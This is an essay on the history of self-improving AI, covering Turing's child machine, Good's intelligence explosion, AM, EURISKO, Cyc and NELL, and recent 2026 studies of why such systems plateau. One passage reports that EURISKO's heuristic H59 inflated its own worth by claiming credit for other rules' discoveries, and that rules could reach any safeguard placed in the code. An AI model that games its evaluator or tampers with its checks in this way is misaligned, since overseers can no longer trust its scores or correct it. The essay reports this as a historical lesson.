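# Half a century of attempts to build self-improving AI: the record and why they stalled

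## What a self-improving system is, and the claim that such systems always stall

A self-improving system is a program that changes its own knowledge, code or learning method and keeps the changes that make it perform better. Researchers have been trying to build such systems since the 1950s. In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007) described the outcome as "consistent failure for half a century". Most of the programs gained quickly at first and then stalled, meaning that running them longer brought few or no further gains even though they could still change themselves. By the time Hall wrote, critics were calling the belief that a machine could go on learning and improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", after the old joke about lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

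The claim that self-improving systems always stall can mean that the systems people have built stopped improving, usually at a disappointingly low level. It can also mean that any possible system would stop. Hall accepted the historical claim for many machines but treated the general one as the interesting question, and he eventually sided with the optimists. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports that critics attribute the lack of sustained success to researchers falling for the bootstrap fallacy. That may explain why people kept trying, but it doesn't explain why the programs stopped improving.

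The dispute continues with far stronger machines. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replied that such scores come from tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that a closed loop with no new input behaves like a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker.

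### Where the idea came from

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing asked how anyone might write a program able to pass for a human in conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might do the job if none of their work had to be thrown away. To save labour, he proposed a "child machine", a program that would simulate a child's mind and that a teacher would then educate to adulthood. He hoped the child's mind would contain little mechanism and many blank sheets.

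Turing did not expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another design and compare the results. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change that would fix it. In this scheme the machine learns, but a person improves its design. Much of the later history consists of attempts to make the program do the experimenter's job.

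Turing also asked whether a machine could "be made to be supercritical", meaning that it would pass a point beyond which ideas would breed more ideas. He suggested that most minds are like an atomic pile below critical size, in which the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, while a few respond to a single idea with a whole theory. He admitted that this analogy was not an argument. John von Neumann had a similar idea about a critical level of complexity for machines that build other machines.

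McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) then included self-improvement in the field's founding document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for ten people and two months to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems and "improve themselves". The fifth of their seven topics, "Self-Improvement", is three sentences long. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine will probably do things best described as self-improvement, that people had already proposed schemes for this that deserved study, and that the question could probably be studied abstractly as well. They did not say which schemes they meant, though their item on neuron nets names nine researchers.

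The idea that self-improvement would run away once it began comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked alongside Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued for what he called an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers later took the argument apart, and with the gaps filled in as Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills them, it goes like this:

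1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than humans can. If humans designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The same reasoning holds for that better machine, and for each of its successors.
5. So, unless something keeps these machines from using their abilities, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

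Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. He did not say how the later machines would do their designing, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The argument depends mainly on step 4, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He lists several ways this might be false. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a 10% increase in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Gains that keep halving in this way compound to no more than about 21%, however many generations follow.

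Good's argument also starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything. Chalmers points out that the climb could in principle begin with a system well below human level, as long as it could improve itself, though he did not think it obvious that such systems exist. Builders in the decades after Good had to try this lower start because they only had systems well below human level. Their programs stalled, but this did not test Good's premises, which concern a machine that nobody had at the time.

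### The loop that the attempts share

The programs look different, but they run the same basic loop. Something proposes a change to the system, and an evaluator decides whether the change is an improvement. The evaluator may be a person, a test, the rules of a game, a proof checker or the system itself. The system keeps or discards the change, and the loop repeats from the resulting version. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "Improver", which in Turing's plan was a man with a notebook.

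A simple self-improving system might be a program that sorts lists of names and can rewrite its own sorting routine. It changes a line, times the new routine on a thousand lists, keeps the change if the routine got faster, and tries another. The program may run out of single-line changes that help, even though a complete rewrite would help a great deal. If the test measures only speed, the program may settle on a routine that finishes at once because it sorts nothing. Or a change that speeds up sorting for short lists may undo an earlier one that did the same for long lists. Liu and colleagues describe similar problems in current AI agents: changes aimed at the wrong component, evaluation criteria that drift away from the actual objective, and modifications that damage abilities the system already had.

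People saw the importance of the evaluator early. Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1966 that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem solving and "some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one". He added that the programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves (reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*). Turing had noticed a related limit, that a teacher who can only reward and punish passes on roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He concluded that the pupil would also need another channel, such as a language for receiving orders.

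### Learning, changing the method, and recursion

Writers use "self-improvement" to mean quite different things, which causes much of the disagreement about the record. The example of a robot learning to pick up objects, from *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), helps distinguish these meanings.

At the lowest level, a training procedure adjusts the robot's grasp after it drops things, so that it drops fewer, but the procedure itself stays as its designers wrote it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the famous learning programs of the 1950s at this level, including Arthur Samuel's checkers player. Their behaviour changed with experience while their learning algorithms stayed fixed.

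At the next level the robot changes its own method. It finds that its training data contain too few cases of objects slipping, so it revises the way it collects practice attempts and uses the revised way from then on. Han and colleagues write the difference as a pair of equations:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

*φ*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

Here *x* is what the robot has learned, *φ* is its learning method, and *D* is the experience it gathers in round *t*. The update *U* turns that experience into skill, and the revision *R* turns it into a new method, which the next update uses. In learning with a fixed method, *φ* never changes.

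Recursive self-improvement, the top level, requires that a system's gains also make it better at producing the next gains. For the robot, this means that the revised way of practising produces better grasping than the old way would have, from the same starting skill and with the same resources. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), however, uses "recursive" for any retained change that alters how the system produces its next improvement, whether or not the alteration helps. The stricter sense is the useful one for judging the record, because Good's argument depends on successors that are better at improving.

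An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can work on its own code and still not reach the top level of self-improvement. Yampolskiy describes what happens when someone runs such a compiler on itself. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3% (the figures are illustrative), and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The gains stop because the faster compiler applies the same tricks as the slower one, only more quickly.

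A small recent experiment suggests that a system at the top level can improve recursively and still plateau. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) put an AI system through one round of improvement, then split the run into two branches with the same budget and the same hidden tests. One branch kept the original improver, and the other used an improver that the system's upper layer had rewritten. The original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one 7.2, so the system had become better at improving. By the fifth round, the gains had shrunk to 0.7 points with the original and 1.4 with the rewritten improver. The rewrite made each step bigger and delayed the plateau, but did not prevent it. Yampolskiy says that the theoretical ideal, in which improvements grow larger with time, cannot stall, but he knew of no working example in 2015.

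This is one system under one budget. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves its highest category for systems that become better at improving themselves in a way that could start a potentially unbounded feedback loop. It finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached that category.

### What "failure" means, and what is missing from the record

Hall judged attempts at self-improving AI a "consistent failure" by a very high standard, and they failed in different ways. Some never began to improve themselves in the way their builders intended. John McCarthy's Advice Taker, proposed in 1958, inspired a good deal of work on planning and on representing knowledge in logic, but according to Hall it never showed the general learning ability that was its purpose. In Hall's view, the early programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their builders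 had marked out, while those that were general "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Other projects did improve themselves, sometimes impressively, and then stalled. We can learn the most from these, because something in them worked at first.

Other systems were never meant to improve without limit. Yampolskiy notes that modestly self-improving software is common. A genetic algorithm, for example, varies a set of candidate solutions and keeps those that score best on a fixed measure. It finds the easy improvements first and then slows down, which its users generally accept because they wanted a good solution to one problem. It would be unfair to count this as a failed attempt at an intelligence explosion. A program may also stop improving because it already performs the task perfectly, as a perfect checkers player does. A stall alone therefore doesn't show whether the system reached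 its own limits or the task left no room for improvement.

The record is also incomplete. People seldom write up projects that came to nothing, and when they do they may be brief. Turing experimented with a child machine of his own and reported the result in one sentence, saying that he had taught it a few things, but by too unorthodox a method for the experiment to count as "really successful". Nobody can tell from this what the machine learned or where it stopped. His 1948 report on machines educated by reward and punishment remained unpublished until 1968, according to the timeline in kube-dojo's *The Imitation Game*. If most of the missing projects failed, the record makes these attempts look more successful than they were, and Hall's verdict stands or should be harsher. The lack of information about causes is a more serious problem, because without it we can't distinguish a project that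 ran out of money or computer memory from one whose program ran out of improvements.

Several kinds of evidence survive, and each answers a different question. Builders' reports, and later re-examinations of them, detail how a program improved and stopped, though the builders chose what to report. Systems that ran for years show whether gains last. Controlled experiments can show whether the gains came from the learned improvements rather than from extra computing time or human help. Mathematical theory establishes what is possible in principle but provides little information about what is practical. Observing the companies that now use AI to build AI bears most directly on the present, but those companies decide what outsiders see.

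## AM and EURISKO: the builders' reports and the later re-examinations

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built two programs meant to extend their own knowledge, and wrote at length about how each worked and where it stopped. AM explored elementary mathematics and got from sets to prime numbers in an hour or two of computing. Lenat built EURISKO to fix what he believed had stopped AM, and it could rewrite the rules that guided its own search. Almost everything people know about the two programs comes from Lenat himself, and until 2023 there was no public copy of the code to check his account against.

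### How AM worked

Lenat's doctoral dissertation, *AM* (1976), described a program for the stage of mathematical research before proof, when mathematicians choose which concepts to define and guess how they are related. AM started with 115 concepts, most of them from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists, equality and the union of two sets. Numbers were not among them, and AM had no means of proving anything.

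Each concept was a record with up to 25 headings, which Lenat called facets. They included the concept's definition, examples, generalisations, and a "worth" between 0 and 1,000. Most facets were blank at the start, and AM's only task was to fill them in, which sometimes meant creating a new concept with blank facets of its own.

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language whose programs are themselves lists, so one program can easily take another apart and change it. The definition of "set of sets", for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its members is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a program that picks out lists whose members are all lists. AM typically made new concepts by small edits like this one, then looked for examples of each new concept.

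AM used a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb for guiding a search, to decide which edits to try. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the later program, gives their number as 243, while the dissertation gives 242 in one place and 250 in another. A heuristic could fill in a facet, create a concept or propose a task. When AM had found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic proposed generalising it, because a slightly less restrictive version might be more interesting. Each heuristic belonged to a particular concept and applied to all the more specialised concepts below it, so a rule about operations in general also applied to addition.

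AM kept proposed tasks on an agenda, each with a list of reasons for doing it, and computed each task's priority from those reasons. It repeatedly took the highest-priority task and ran the relevant heuristics, usually for less than half a minute. The heuristics also did most of the evaluating, by raising or lowering a concept's worth as results came in. A concept gained worth if, for instance, it turned up in an unexpected pattern. Lenat, watching at the terminal, was the only outside check on whether a concept was any good.

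### From lists to numbers to primes

Lenat published a task-by-task trace of a run that he thought was perhaps AM's best overall. At task 41, AM looked for pairs of equal structures and found hardly any, which led to the task of generalising equality. A Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first elements are equal and then applying the same test to the rest of each list, until both run out. Without the check on the first elements, the program still goes through both lists but only tests whether they end together. AM made an edit of this kind at task 42 and obtained the relation "same size", along with several other relations that led nowhere.

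AM then arrived at numbers using a rule called CANONIZE. Given a loose relation and a strict one, the rule searches for a way to rewrite objects so that any two related by the loose relation are also related by the strict one after rewriting. For "same size" and "equal", AM found that it could replace every element with the same symbol, T. The lists (A B C) and (X Y Z) differ but have the same size, so both become a collection of three Ts. Lenat named these collections "Numbers".

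AM arrived at arithmetic by applying its old operations to the new objects. Combining two collections of Ts is addition, and removing one from another is subtraction. AM reached multiplication in four different ways, which raised that operation's worth. By inverting multiplication, AM found all the ways to factor a number, and from these it defined a number's divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, so AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they have. None had zero, and only 1 had one. Many had exactly two, and Lenat told the program to call these "Primes". AM also noticed that the numbers with three divisors seemed to be exactly the squares of the primes. By task 181 it had conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of just one collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic.

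Seventeen tasks later in the trace, AM arrives at what Lenat calls Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trace records only that every even number AM tried could be written as a sum of primes, with no limit on how many. That is trivially true, since any even number can be built from 2s, as 6 is 2 + 2 + 2. Lenat states the conjecture with two primes elsewhere in the dissertation, so the short trace may leave out a restriction to pairs. But Lenat, not AM, named the pattern, and the name suggests a good deal of mathematics that AM didn't have.

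Lenat wrote that AM received no help from the user in this run, but the trace shows that he also gave it algorithms for square roots, factoring and finding divisors, because its own were too slow. AM's later tasks depended on having plenty of examples to look through, though the algorithms were not themselves the discoveries.

Lenat tried damaging AM to see which parts mattered. When he gave every starting concept the same worth, AM made much the same discoveries but took about three times as long over each. Choosing at random among the top twenty tasks also slowed it by a factor of about three. When he reset the worths, kept every task ever proposed and picked from all of them at random, AM slowed down at least a hundredfold, so the heuristics and the agenda did matter. Removing just the concept of equality did the most damage. AM never reached numbers and instead derived boring facts about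 lists and sets. These were informal trials by the program's author, but they suggest that AM's most impressive line of discovery depended on a concept that happened to be among those it started with.

### Where AM stopped

A typical run of AM lasted about 200 tasks and ended when the computer ran out of memory. AM's performance had already begun to decline by then, so memory wasn't the main problem. AM had grown from 115 concepts to about 300. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners and 100 were acceptable, and that AM had wasted effort on another 60.

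Lenat first blamed AM's limits on its inability to produce good new heuristics. Its rules were about sets, lists and operations, so when it moved on to numbers and primes, it had few specific rules and had to rely on very general ones, such as rules about objects of any kind. AM kept adding to its knowledge, but its learning method stayed almost the same. Lenat thought heuristics were hard to create in advance because they are mostly "compiled hindsight". Still, he suspected that the right ten rules for making rules could correct the deficiency, and he suggested that the history of mathematics might be essentially the history of new heuristics.

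### EURISKO: heuristics that edit heuristics

Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 to test this diagnosis. Lenat (1983) explained in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that the program did everything AM did and added two steps. It occasionally had to abstract new heuristics from its experience and, more rarely, change its representation, the form in which it recorded what it knew.

The main design change was to treat each heuristic as a concept like any other. It had a record with facets (renamed slots), a worth, and a history of how often it had been used and with what result. A heuristic such as "if an operation has often been useful, try generalising it" could therefore apply to another heuristic, or to itself, without a separate set of higher-level rules.

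In an example Lenat gives, EURISKO had often used a heuristic called H12 with success, so another heuristic triggered an attempt to generalise it. EURISKO found that the conditions for considering H12 were joined by "and", and changed this to "or". The new version came up for consideration much more often but was relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. Most of these rules would be too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. One of them and a variant of another became permanent. This changed the learning method in the full sense, though the gain was avoiding one kind of bad edit.

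EURISKO's best-known result came from a war game called Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships, so there were far too many possible fleets to search exhaustively. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand from the rules, which ran to more than a hundred pages, and supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships with one huge gun each. The game's designers had modelled the problem mathematically and arrived at a similar fleet.

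EURISKO then repeated the following cycle:

1. It altered a fleet, at first at random, within what the rules allowed.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser, and framed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winning design.
4. It checked these rules against the records of past battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.
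5. It used the surviving rules to guide the next alterations.

After many rounds, the fleet consisted of 96 mostly slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. It also included a tiny ship that no normal enemy could hit. EURISKO had discovered this design by accident, when the other side could not destroy a lifeboat that was the only survivor of a beaten fleet. Other features exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

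This fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its specific design rules were now useless, but most of its general heuristics still held. One was that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. This heuristic quickly led to a ship with almost no defences, which had a key role in the second fleet.

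### What the tournament wins are evidence of

Lenat reported that EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleet problem. About every 12 hours of that time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. On that schedule he would have stepped in roughly a hundred times. Lenat divided the credit for the win 60/40 in his favour and said that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone. That is plausible, but he didn't report a run without his interventions.

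The system evaluated fleets and heuristics differently. The battle simulator judged fleets automatically by whether they won or lost, so that part of the loop could run overnight without Lenat. The heuristics that the program used to improve its fleets were harder to judge. EURISKO kept a worth for each one and tested some of them in battle, but it still needed Lenat every morning to catch bad rules that would otherwise have wasted enormous amounts of time before the program corrected them.

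The 1982 fleet is the best evidence in the record that EURISKO's gains helped it make further gains, because heuristics it had learned under one set of rules helped it under another. To measure how much they helped, Lenat would have needed a second run on the 1982 rules without them, and he doesn't mention one. The tournament results can't settle the matter either, because another entrant had found much of the same design and took second place with it in 1981. That fleet had heavy armour, few large weapons and low agility, though it was less extreme than EURISKO's and lacked the unhittable ship.

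Lenat did compare results with and without learned heuristics in another domain. EURISKO simulated a population of competing animals, in which the fittest produced mutated offspring, and it learned heuristics about which mutations belong together. A change towards thicker fur, for example, might come with a thicker layer of fat and smaller ears. Lenat reported, without giving figures in the 1983 paper, that evolution made almost no progress with random mutation and rapid progress when the heuristics guided it.

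EURISKO also stalled in the Traveller game, though Lenat mentions this only in passing. In one run, the program had given the fleet problem a separate agenda. The agenda shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and some days later EURISKO merged it back into the general agenda for games. In this case the task may have been partly to blame, because the program's discoveries were mostly loopholes in a fixed set of rules, and the supply of loopholes is limited. Lenat illustrated the general point with a simulator of Newtonian physics. A program that experiments in it may rediscover Newton's laws or restate them in another form, but it can't discover relativity, because the simulator doesn't include relativistic effects.

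### Mathematics, and EURISKO's changes to itself

EURISKO's results in mathematics were more modest than its tournament wins. It started with about 200 mathematical concepts and 50 heuristics, which covered most of what AM's 243 had done. Lenat and two colleagues, W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, had condensed the heuristics themselves. In about 500 hours the program considered another thousand concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot.

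Lenat quotes one of EURISKO's better heuristics: if you are going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO derived this after finding that it could multiply numbers quickly, but took so long to find all the ways to factor one that searching for a better method would have saved time overall. The advice is sound, but it applies to computing in general. EURISKO produced no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which AM had lacked and Lenat had built EURISKO to find. He suggested that mathematicians may have explored these fields too thoroughly for a shallow search to find much, or that the rigid, traditional way he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge may have been at fault.

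EURISKO could also change its own code. Lisp has two tests for sameness. EQUAL compares the contents of two things, while the faster EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO found that EQ is a special case of EQUAL and began substituting one for the other in its own program. Most of these changes were useless or introduced errors, but a few were improvements. The work also exposed a small flaw, soon fixed, that made EQUAL needlessly slow in the version of Lisp EURISKO ran on. But once EURISKO had arrived at the concept of an atom, Lisp's basic indivisible object, it could overwrite atoms in a way that wrecked the system it was running in.

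EURISKO failed at the most ambitious kind of self-modification, which was improving its own control procedure. Lenat had stored this procedure, which chose topics, tasks and rules, in the same form as the program's other knowledge so that the program could modify it. He reported that such modification "has always resulted in bugs", and blamed the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

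Another failure was in credit assignment, working out which earlier change or rule deserves credit for a later success. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon had a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see why it was rated so highly. They watched it closely and found that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers without having contributed anything. This was very hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and so to any safeguard Lenat might put there. He eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not change.

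This fix limits the idea of a system that can change everything about itself. If the system can modify its evaluator, a rule that raises its own score can spread as easily as one that does useful work. EURISKO simply kept whatever had a high worth, and a rule could easily get a high worth by putting its name on other rules' discoveries. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, this heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem.

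### Lenat's second diagnosis: Lisp suited mathematics

By 1983 Lenat no longer thought missing heuristics were the underlying problem. He had assumed that AM's methods could explore heuristics as they had explored sets and numbers, but when he tried it, the results were repeatedly terrible. The kinds of edits that had turned useful mathematical concepts into other useful concepts made useful heuristics useless or worse.

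Lenat's new explanation was that AM had searched among short Lisp programs rather than mathematical concepts. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many short Lisp programs happen to define something a mathematician would recognise. For example, changing one clause in a program a few lines long turns "equal" into "same size", a basic idea of arithmetic. He wrote that, seen this way, it looks "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

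The explanation also accounts for the stall. AM built each new concept out of earlier ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Small edits often turn a short definition into another meaningful one, but they usually break a long one. The heuristics had this problem from the beginning, because each had an "if" part and a "then" part, and many of these blocks of code were more than a page long.

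Lenat responded by breaking up the blocks. He noticed, for example, that many heuristics printed a message as their last action, so he created a slot for final messages and moved that code into it. He did the same for dozens of other kinds of condition and action. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce a high proportion of good heuristics again. In programming, too, EURISKO succeeded in changing only the Lisp functions that Lenat had described in this divided form.

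This diagnosis explains more than the first one, since it accounts for AM's early success, its later decline, and the same method's failure on heuristics. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because Lenat made many other changes over those six years and gave no count of good and bad heuristics before and after the split. He also listed conditions under which automated discovery should work, such as a large unexplored subject and a natural language for describing it, and then used the list to explain his programs' successes and failures. He admitted that this was circular, because he had derived the conditions from those same results.

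The remedy also requires somebody to keep inventing new slots, because a set that suits today's heuristics will not suit the more complicated ones that come later. EURISKO could do some of this itself. When it was designing computer chips, the slot listing a device's parts grew to hundreds of entries in some cases, and EURISKO split it into separate slots for gates, wires and so on. Lenat considered this one of the most important things the program could do in the long run, but said that it happened rarely. He made the largest change of representation in the chip work, from individual materials to conduction paths, on the advice of a human expert, James Gibbons, who thought the program was working at too low a level of detail.

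### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna asked whether the program Lenat described had produced the results he reported. Lenat had written that AM's whole control structure was to pick the top task from the agenda and carry it out. Ritchie and Hanna found that not all the heuristics were separate rules that such a simple procedure could run. Some were mixed in with the control code, and others depended on what had happened earlier in the run. Some of the published rules also used undefined terms. One applied if two expressions were "structurally similar", so its effect depended on how the program judged similarity. Much of the discovery might therefore have happened in code that readers never saw. Another rule raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned, so Lenat could have steered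 AM towards promising ideas without meaning to.

The dissertation supports part of this. Lenat wanted to measure how much each heuristic contributed, but concluded that he couldn't easily do so because many of them were interwoven in large pieces of code. As a result, neither he nor anyone else could say which heuristics were responsible for AM's discoveries.

Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). They conceded that any system that generates enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an observer can read as sophisticated mathematics. But they thought this was interesting in itself, and that researchers should look for other languages in which short random expressions are likely to mean something useful.

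The concession weakens some of the claims that had made AM famous. If short Lisp programs are so rich in mathematics, then some of AM's apparent skill in searching came from the space it searched, and some of the meaning of its results came from the person reading them. But AM's way of choosing tasks also mattered, since the program slowed down so much when Lenat made the choice random. Experiments are needed to work out how much credit belongs to the heuristics, the language and the observer, and other researchers had trouble doing them. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, noted that very little work had built on the apparent breakthrough in the fifteen years since, and that AM's behaviour had been difficult to replicate or extend.

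### Haase: a system must be able to use its own output

Ken Haase at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was one of the few people who tried to rebuild AM and EURISKO. He partly rebuilt them from Lenat's descriptions, then began his own discovery program, Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase argued that such a program can keep going only if the concepts it produces can be fed back into the process that produced them.

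He supported this with a simple count. If a program starts with *n* concepts and has a fixed number of ways to combine them, each taking at most *k* concepts at a time, the number of new definitions it can make directly is at most a polynomial in *n* of order *k*. With AM's 115 starting concepts and combinations of two, each way of combining gives about 13,000 possibilities. A computer can easily try them all, and then the program is finished. If the new concepts can themselves be combined, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The program then won't run out of things to try, but it needs good heuristics to find the few worth trying.

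Some of AM's rules met Haase's condition. One defined a new concept as the overlap of two old ones, whenever some but not all examples of the first were also examples of the second. The result was an ordinary concept, so it could overlap with others in turn. But CANONIZE, the rule that had taken AM from lists to numbers, did not meet the condition. According to Haase, AM used CANONIZE only once, and the way the rule worked made it impossible to use again.

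The rule could group lists in only a few ways, based on simple changes such as reordering, adding or altering elements. When it had grouped lists by size, it represented each group with a single token, a collection of identical Ts. A collection of three Ts has only one order and no elements to tell apart, so the rule could do nothing further with it. The rule had produced the most important step in the whole run, from collections to numbers, but Lenat himself supplied the connection between three Ts and all possible collections of three things by calling the tokens "Numbers".

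Haase gave Cyrano a different version of the rule, which represents the number five as the class of all lists with five elements, in the same form as every other concept in the system. The rule can then, in principle, group numbers as it grouped lists, for example by their remainder after division, which would lead to modular arithmetic. It could also group pairs of numbers, which would lead to fractions.

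These were still predictions in 1987. Haase wrote that the real results would come from Cyrano's progress, and that the program hadn't yet advanced far enough to show how to choose among all the concepts it could now generate. His argument explains why one important part of AM could never repeat its success, but it does not show that AM would have gone much further with that part repaired. AM's other rules did accept their own output, and they still ran into the problem Lenat had described, in which definitions grew too long to edit usefully. Both diagnoses are about representation, but a system could have either problem without the other. Lenat's concerns how often a small change produces something useful, and Haase's concerns whether the system can make any further change at all.

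Cao and Yang (2026) make a similar argument about present-day AI in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. They argue that current systems search very well within the concepts they have but rarely add new ones on their own. They propose that a new concept should meet two conditions. It must shorten the solutions to a whole family of problems by more than the length of its own definition, and it must let the system solve some problems that it couldn't solve before with the same amount of searching. For example, a concept that takes ten lines to define and saves three lines in each of twenty solutions saves fifty lines overall. Their test case is also AM's most famous one. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never been exposed to mathematics, and ask whether it would come up with the concept of number. They say that no current system does this, but they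 present it as a thought experiment. By their conditions, AM's "Numbers" were a good start, because they made arithmetic short and easy to define, but the program's later concepts helped it much less.

Lenat himself moved on to Cyc, a project to supply a machine with common-sense knowledge.

### The recovered source code

The code for both programs turned up in November 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023), a post by a pseudonymous programmer, describes the search. Lenat had said in recent decades that he had kept no copy. But his dissertation told readers which files to take if they wanted to "steal AM", and White_Flame searched for those file names, which led to SAILDART, a public archive of the old Stanford AI laboratory's computer files. Lenat's own files, including AM, EURISKO and material on the Traveller game, had been behind a password until his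 death earlier that year.

White_Flame put the code online and later added that another user, seveno4, had run EURISKO "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern revival of the version of Lisp that Lenat used. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 explains how to compile, load and start the program, so anyone can now run it.

Enough of EURISKO survives to run, which settles the doubt about whether it was a real program. Researchers can also now compare the published heuristics with the code that implemented them, which Ritchie and Hanna could not do. For example, they can check how AM decided that two expressions were "structurally similar".

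seveno4 got the program running but reports no results that would test Lenat's claims: no fleets, no new heuristics, and nothing about how long EURISKO goes on finding things before it stalls. The most useful experiment would repeat the Traveller work from the original starting fleet without anyone deleting bad heuristics every morning, and compare it with a run in which EURISKO can't create heuristics. The first run would show how much of the 60% that Lenat claimed for himself was necessary, and the comparison would show how much the learned heuristics added to trial and error in the simulator. The original work took 1,300 hours on an early-1980s Xerox machine, and a modern computer should need far less time. An exact repetition may still be impossible, because EURISKO's knowledge changed as it ran and the surviving files may not include the state from which Lenat started in 1981.

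## Cyc and NELL: systems meant to keep learning for years

After EURISKO, Lenat concluded that his programs had stopped because they knew too little, and in 1984 he began Cyc to supply the missing knowledge. The plan was for people to enter common sense by hand for about ten years, after which the program would learn mostly on its own. In 2010 a group at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which needed far less help before it began teaching itself from the web. It ran day and night for years. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) points out that nobody had let AM, EURISKO or similar programs learn continuously for a sustained period.

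### The theory behind Cyc

Lenat (1989) wrote in *When Will Machines Learn?* that "the more you know, the more (and faster) you can learn." He thought that people learn mainly at the fringe of what they already know, often by analogy, so a program that knows little must learn slowly. He saw two ways to give a machine as much knowledge as a person. It could be given a body and raised like a child, or people could "prime the pump" by writing down the tens of millions of facts, rules and stories that a newspaper writer assumes every reader knows. He chose the second.

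The original plan, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), explained how a large stock of knowledge would make further knowledge easier to add. Cyc stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots much like AM's. To add a concept, a person would find a similar frame, copy it and edit whatever differed. The closest match is often poor in a system with a few hundred frames, but it should need little editing in a very large one.

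Cyc was meant to eventually do some of the editing itself. For example, it might have an analogy between medicine and warfare, in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it had a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could propose one and make most of the substitutions, leaving a person much less to write. If this worked, each addition would make the next one easier, as recursive self-improvement requires.

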